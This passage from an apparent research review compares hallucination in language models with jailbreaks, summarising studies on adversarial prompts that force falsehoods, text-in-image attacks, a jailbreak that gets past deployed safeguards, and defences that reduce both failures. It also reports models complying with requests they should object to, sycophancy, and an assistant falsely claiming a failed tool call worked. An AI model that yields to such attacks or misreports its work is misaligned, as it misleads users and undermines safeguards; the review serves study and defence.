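| The original question | 92% | 54% |
| Random tokens | 81% | 31% |

The paper does not give the number of questions, but every rate is a multiple of 1/26, so there were probably 26. The success rate on Llama 2 rose to 65% with 30 random tokens instead of 20, as expected if a longer prompt gives the search more tokens to change.

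Yao and colleagues also offer a proof that changes to the input can make an attention block, a basic component of these models, produce any chosen output. The proof replaces the internal representation of every input token with that of the token the attacker wants. It would also work if the attacker wanted a true answer, so it shows that inputs can control outputs in general and is not specific to false ones.

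The experiments show that a model can state a falsehood about something it normally gets right, and that the prompt need not make sense to a person. But ordinary hallucinations may not arise this way. The search tried many prompts and kept those that made the chosen falsehood more likely, whereas people who get a wrong birthday from a model have usually just asked for the date. The models could also answer the questions correctly, while Kalai and colleagues' theory concerns facts that a model lacks. The search method can make a model write almost anything, so it could produce false statements whatever usually causes them.

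Some of the optimised prompts also contained part of the target answer. When the target was the claim that Barry Diller founded Apple, the search inserted the word "Barry", so the model may have been following a hint. In another published example, Llama 2 hallucinated without an optimised prompt. Asked what divides the Earth into its northern and southern hemispheres, it named the South Pole and placed it at zero degrees latitude.

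Prompts can cause models to make false statements without any search for adversarial inputs. Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked six models to develop a scientific prediction method by fusing the periodic table with tarot cards. A control prompt of nearly the same length asked them to compare the two subjects. OpenAI's o3 scored the replies from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation), and replies to the fusion prompt scored significantly higher than replies to the control. Replies to a sensible question about geometric tilings in traditional crafts scored lower than the control, so combining subjects was not enough to raise the score.

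The evidence is limited, since each model wrote only three replies to the main prompt and o3, one of the six models, graded each reply five times. The grading scale also penalised speculation, which the prompt had asked for. Still, this failure resembles a jailbreak more closely than a wrong birthday does, because the models generally knew enough to object that tarot has no scientific basis, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but most complied.

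### Wrong answers from models that know the facts

Tests of newer models confirm that missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a biography that fitted both people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Two separate probe questions tested whether it knew the relevant facts about each scientist.

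The table shows four models at their higher reasoning setting.

| | Wrong overall | Wrong when both probes were correct | Wrong otherwise | Share of errors with both probes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80% |

The models made errors far more often when they failed a probe, so knowledge matters. But they usually passed both probes, so a large share of their errors concerned facts they could state when asked directly. They failed both probes in at most 5.5% of the errors. Some correct probe answers may have been lucky guesses, which would make the models look better informed than they were. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the other models' rates.

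When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could evidently compare the candidates when given the facts. More reasoning usually reduced errors without the profiles too, cutting Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, though Gemini did slightly worse with it.

Hu and colleagues suggest that models fail because a common association from pretraining outweighs the decisive detail in a description. For example, a model might answer "Einstein" even when told that the physicist did not formulate special relativity, because the theory and the name so often occur together. Every model failed less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. The researchers therefore attribute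 the failures to more specific links between people and their fields, awards or institutions. They could not inspect the pretraining data, so this explanation remains untested.

Hu and colleagues' theory has the same Bayesian form as Wolf and colleagues' argument about jailbreaks, but the prompt has the opposite effect. Wolf and colleagues argue that a jailbreak supplies strong evidence for a kind of text that safety training had made rare, whereas Hu and colleagues argue that the prompt's evidence is too weak to override an association that pretraining had made common.

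A second test used 500 everyday choices in which an obvious cue suggests the wrong action. In an example of this type, the user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the test ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Each prompt contained the constraint that determined the right answer, and nobody was attacking the model, though such questions may be rare enough in training data that unfamiliarity contributed to the errors. Many people would call these errors reasoning mistakes, not hallucinations.

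Both tests force a choice between two options, so they reveal little about how often models invent facts in open-ended answers or fail to admit uncertainty. The results add a cause to Kalai and colleagues' theory without contradicting it.

### Do the two failures share a mechanism?

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim that hallucination and unsafe output share a cause, in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*. They tested two open models that accept images, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and found that defences designed against one failure also reduced the other. The table gives the share of correct answers on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination about images, and the success rate of harmful requests made with FigStep, an attack that puts text into a picture.

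| Defence | Designed against | Correct, LLaVA-1.5 | Correct, MiniGPT-4 | Attack success, LLaVA-1.5 | Attack success, MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 41.2% | 34.8% | 27.4% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 33.2% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 30.4% | 36.4% | 28.6% |
| AdaShield | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 23.6% |

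These effects are large, and a second hallucination test and a second attack gave similar results. Both methods designed to reduce hallucination even stopped more attacks than Goal Prioritization did.

However, hallucination and unsafe output may have different causes even if the same methods reduce both. The methods designed against hallucination change how a model distributes its attention, which could help it answer questions about a picture and also disrupt an attack that depends on the model reading text in a picture in a particular way. The defences against jailbreaks add instructions to the prompt, which may make the model examine its input more carefully. General caution could also account for some of the drop in unsafe answers, and Jin and colleagues do not report testing whether the defended models refused more harmless requests. But caution alone would not produce more correct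 answers, so it cannot explain all of the results.

They also give a mathematical argument that treats a jailbreak as a search for an input that makes a chosen output likely, and hallucination as a search for an input that concentrates the model's attention on a chosen position. In the experiments, both quantities improved over 80 steps, and the directions of change were very similar (similarity above 0.93, where 1 means identical).

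This is weak support for a link between the failures themselves. The mathematical model of hallucination does not represent truth, and a language model that attends closely to one part of a prompt may well answer correctly. The proof that the two searches converge assumes that one weight in the formula approaches zero, but the proof that they push the input in similar directions assumes that the same weight is large. The 50 prompts were common-sense questions taken from Yao and colleagues, so the "jailbreak" search probably had no refusal to overcome. It was a search for a way to produce a chosen answer, much like the one in the original study.

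A more specific proposal is that both failures come from over-compliance, a model's tendency to go along with prompts it should object to. *H-Neurons* (2025) uses a simple classifier to find a small set of neurons whose activity signals hallucination, then changes their activity to test whether they also cause over-compliance. According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), the earlier study presents these neurons as a single signal behind hallucination, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The earlier study showed that the classifier transferred between datasets, but it did not directly measure whether different tasks involve the same neurons.

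Over-compliance would explain Sato's results quite well, but it explains less well why a model gives a wrong birthday, particularly when the user has asked for an answer only if the model knows it. A model that didn't know the birthday would comply with that request by saying "I don't know".

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) gives evidence that the mechanisms behind hallucination and unsafe output are at least partly separate. It reports a trade-off between truthfulness and refusal, whereas the two would probably improve together if a single fault caused both problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, to separate the features linked to refusal from those linked to hallucination. By protecting the refusal features during fine-tuning, they kept the models safe without increasing hallucination. The features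 may still interact, since there would be no trade-off if they were entirely independent.

### False content in jailbroken replies

Hallucination and unsafe output often occur in the same reply. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that standard tests count many replies as successful jailbreaks even though they contain errors that would make them useless to an attacker. Some are factually wrong, and others ignore details in the prompt, contradict the request or become incoherent. The researchers call all of these hallucinations. This use of the word is broader than usual, since it covers a reply that argues against hatred when asked to promote it, which has only failed to do what the attacker wanted.

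Their own evaluation, BabyBLUE, first checks whether a reply is harmful in the ordinary sense. Depending on the request, it then checks whether the text is coherent, whether any code runs and whether factual claims agree with reference answers from human experts. A model that answers a harmful request with false information has failed both to refuse and to be accurate.

The measure that Nikolić and colleagues call the jailbreak tax helps to separate the two. It compares a model's accuracy under a successful jailbreak with its accuracy before it learned to refuse:

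jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

If a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly before it is jailbroken and 60% afterwards, the jailbreak tax is 25%, because the model has lost a quarter of its original accuracy. Of every 100 jailbroken answers, 40 are wrong, but the original model would have got 20 wrong anyway, so the attack accounts for only the other 20. Counting all 40 as a side effect of jailbreaking would overstate how much the attack damages the model's answers.

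Jailbreaking can remove a model's restraint without making its answers much less accurate, which suggests that the two failures don't share a single cause. If they did, stronger attacks should generally produce worse answers. Zhu and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy in the most capable model they tested, and they point to one attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that gets past deployed safeguards with almost no loss. They used harmless biology questions and models from a single company, but their results still show that jailbroken replies need not be false.

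### Comparing the two failures

A survey by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, distinguishes hallucinations from jailbreaks by trigger and intent. Hallucinations arise spontaneously, typically when the input is complex or the subject unfamiliar, while attackers cause jailbreaks on purpose. This distinction is useful for sorting incidents, but the attacker's intent does not explain what happened inside the model. Yao and colleagues' falsehoods also fit both categories, since they are hallucinations that somebody deliberately caused. The survey is also inconsistent, because it earlier describes jailbreaking as "a structural hallucination".

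The usual causes differ more clearly when several features are set side by side.

| | Hallucination | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | An ordinary question | A harmful request, often disguised, or sometimes an ordinary task |
| What is missing | A fact, the use of a known fact, or an admission of uncertainty | Restraint, and sometimes recognition of the harm |
| Role of the data | Facts are rare or absent, and false text adds further errors | Pretraining supplies harmful abilities, and safety training may restrain them unevenly |
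| Signs inside the model | Uncertainty in some cases, confidence in others | A weak refusal signal, often with a clear harm signal |
| Main remedies | Supplying facts and rewarding admissions of uncertainty | Strengthening refusal, filtering requests and removing dangerous knowledge |

The least settled part of this comparison is whether hallucination and unsafe output show different internal signs. Yao and colleagues found that their attacks often left a model uncertain about its first token. A rule that refused such prompts blocked 62% of the edited questions and 46% of the random-token prompts, but none of the original questions. A model guessing a birthday might show similar uncertainty. But Hu and colleagues found that models were often confident in their wrong answers about scientists. On Llama 3.1 8B, methods based on uncertainty or activations separated right answers from wrong ones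 with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. A method that checked the answers against both scientists' profiles reached 0.99.

In some hallucinations and some jailbreaks, a model contains the relevant information but does not use it in its output. It can encode which scientist won a prize and still name the wrong one, or encode that a request is harmful and still answer it. This is the best reason to expect hallucinations and jailbreaks to share some mechanisms. It does not apply to facts the model never learned or to jailbreaks that hide the harm.

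Some outputs are both hallucinated and unsafe. For example, if an assistant tells a user that a failed tool call worked, the reply is false, and Feng and colleagues also count it as unsafe. Unfamiliar inputs can contribute to either failure. Chen and colleagues describe role-playing systems in which attackers exploit a model's tendency to drift out of character, so hallucination helps to produce unsafe output.

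Hallucination and unsafe output differ most clearly in their remedies. Refusal can extend from a few examples to many new requests, as when training on 15 plain harmful requests helped models reject disguised ones, but a model cannot learn a missing birthday from any number of examples about other people's birthdays. Giving a model more facts can reduce hallucination while making unsafe output more likely. Profiles of the scientists removed nearly all the errors in the test by Hu and colleagues, while a supplied passage undid the effect of filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Removing a subject from the training data can do the reverse. A model that has never read about a poison cannot accurately explain how to use it, but it may invent an answer if its training rewarded guessing.
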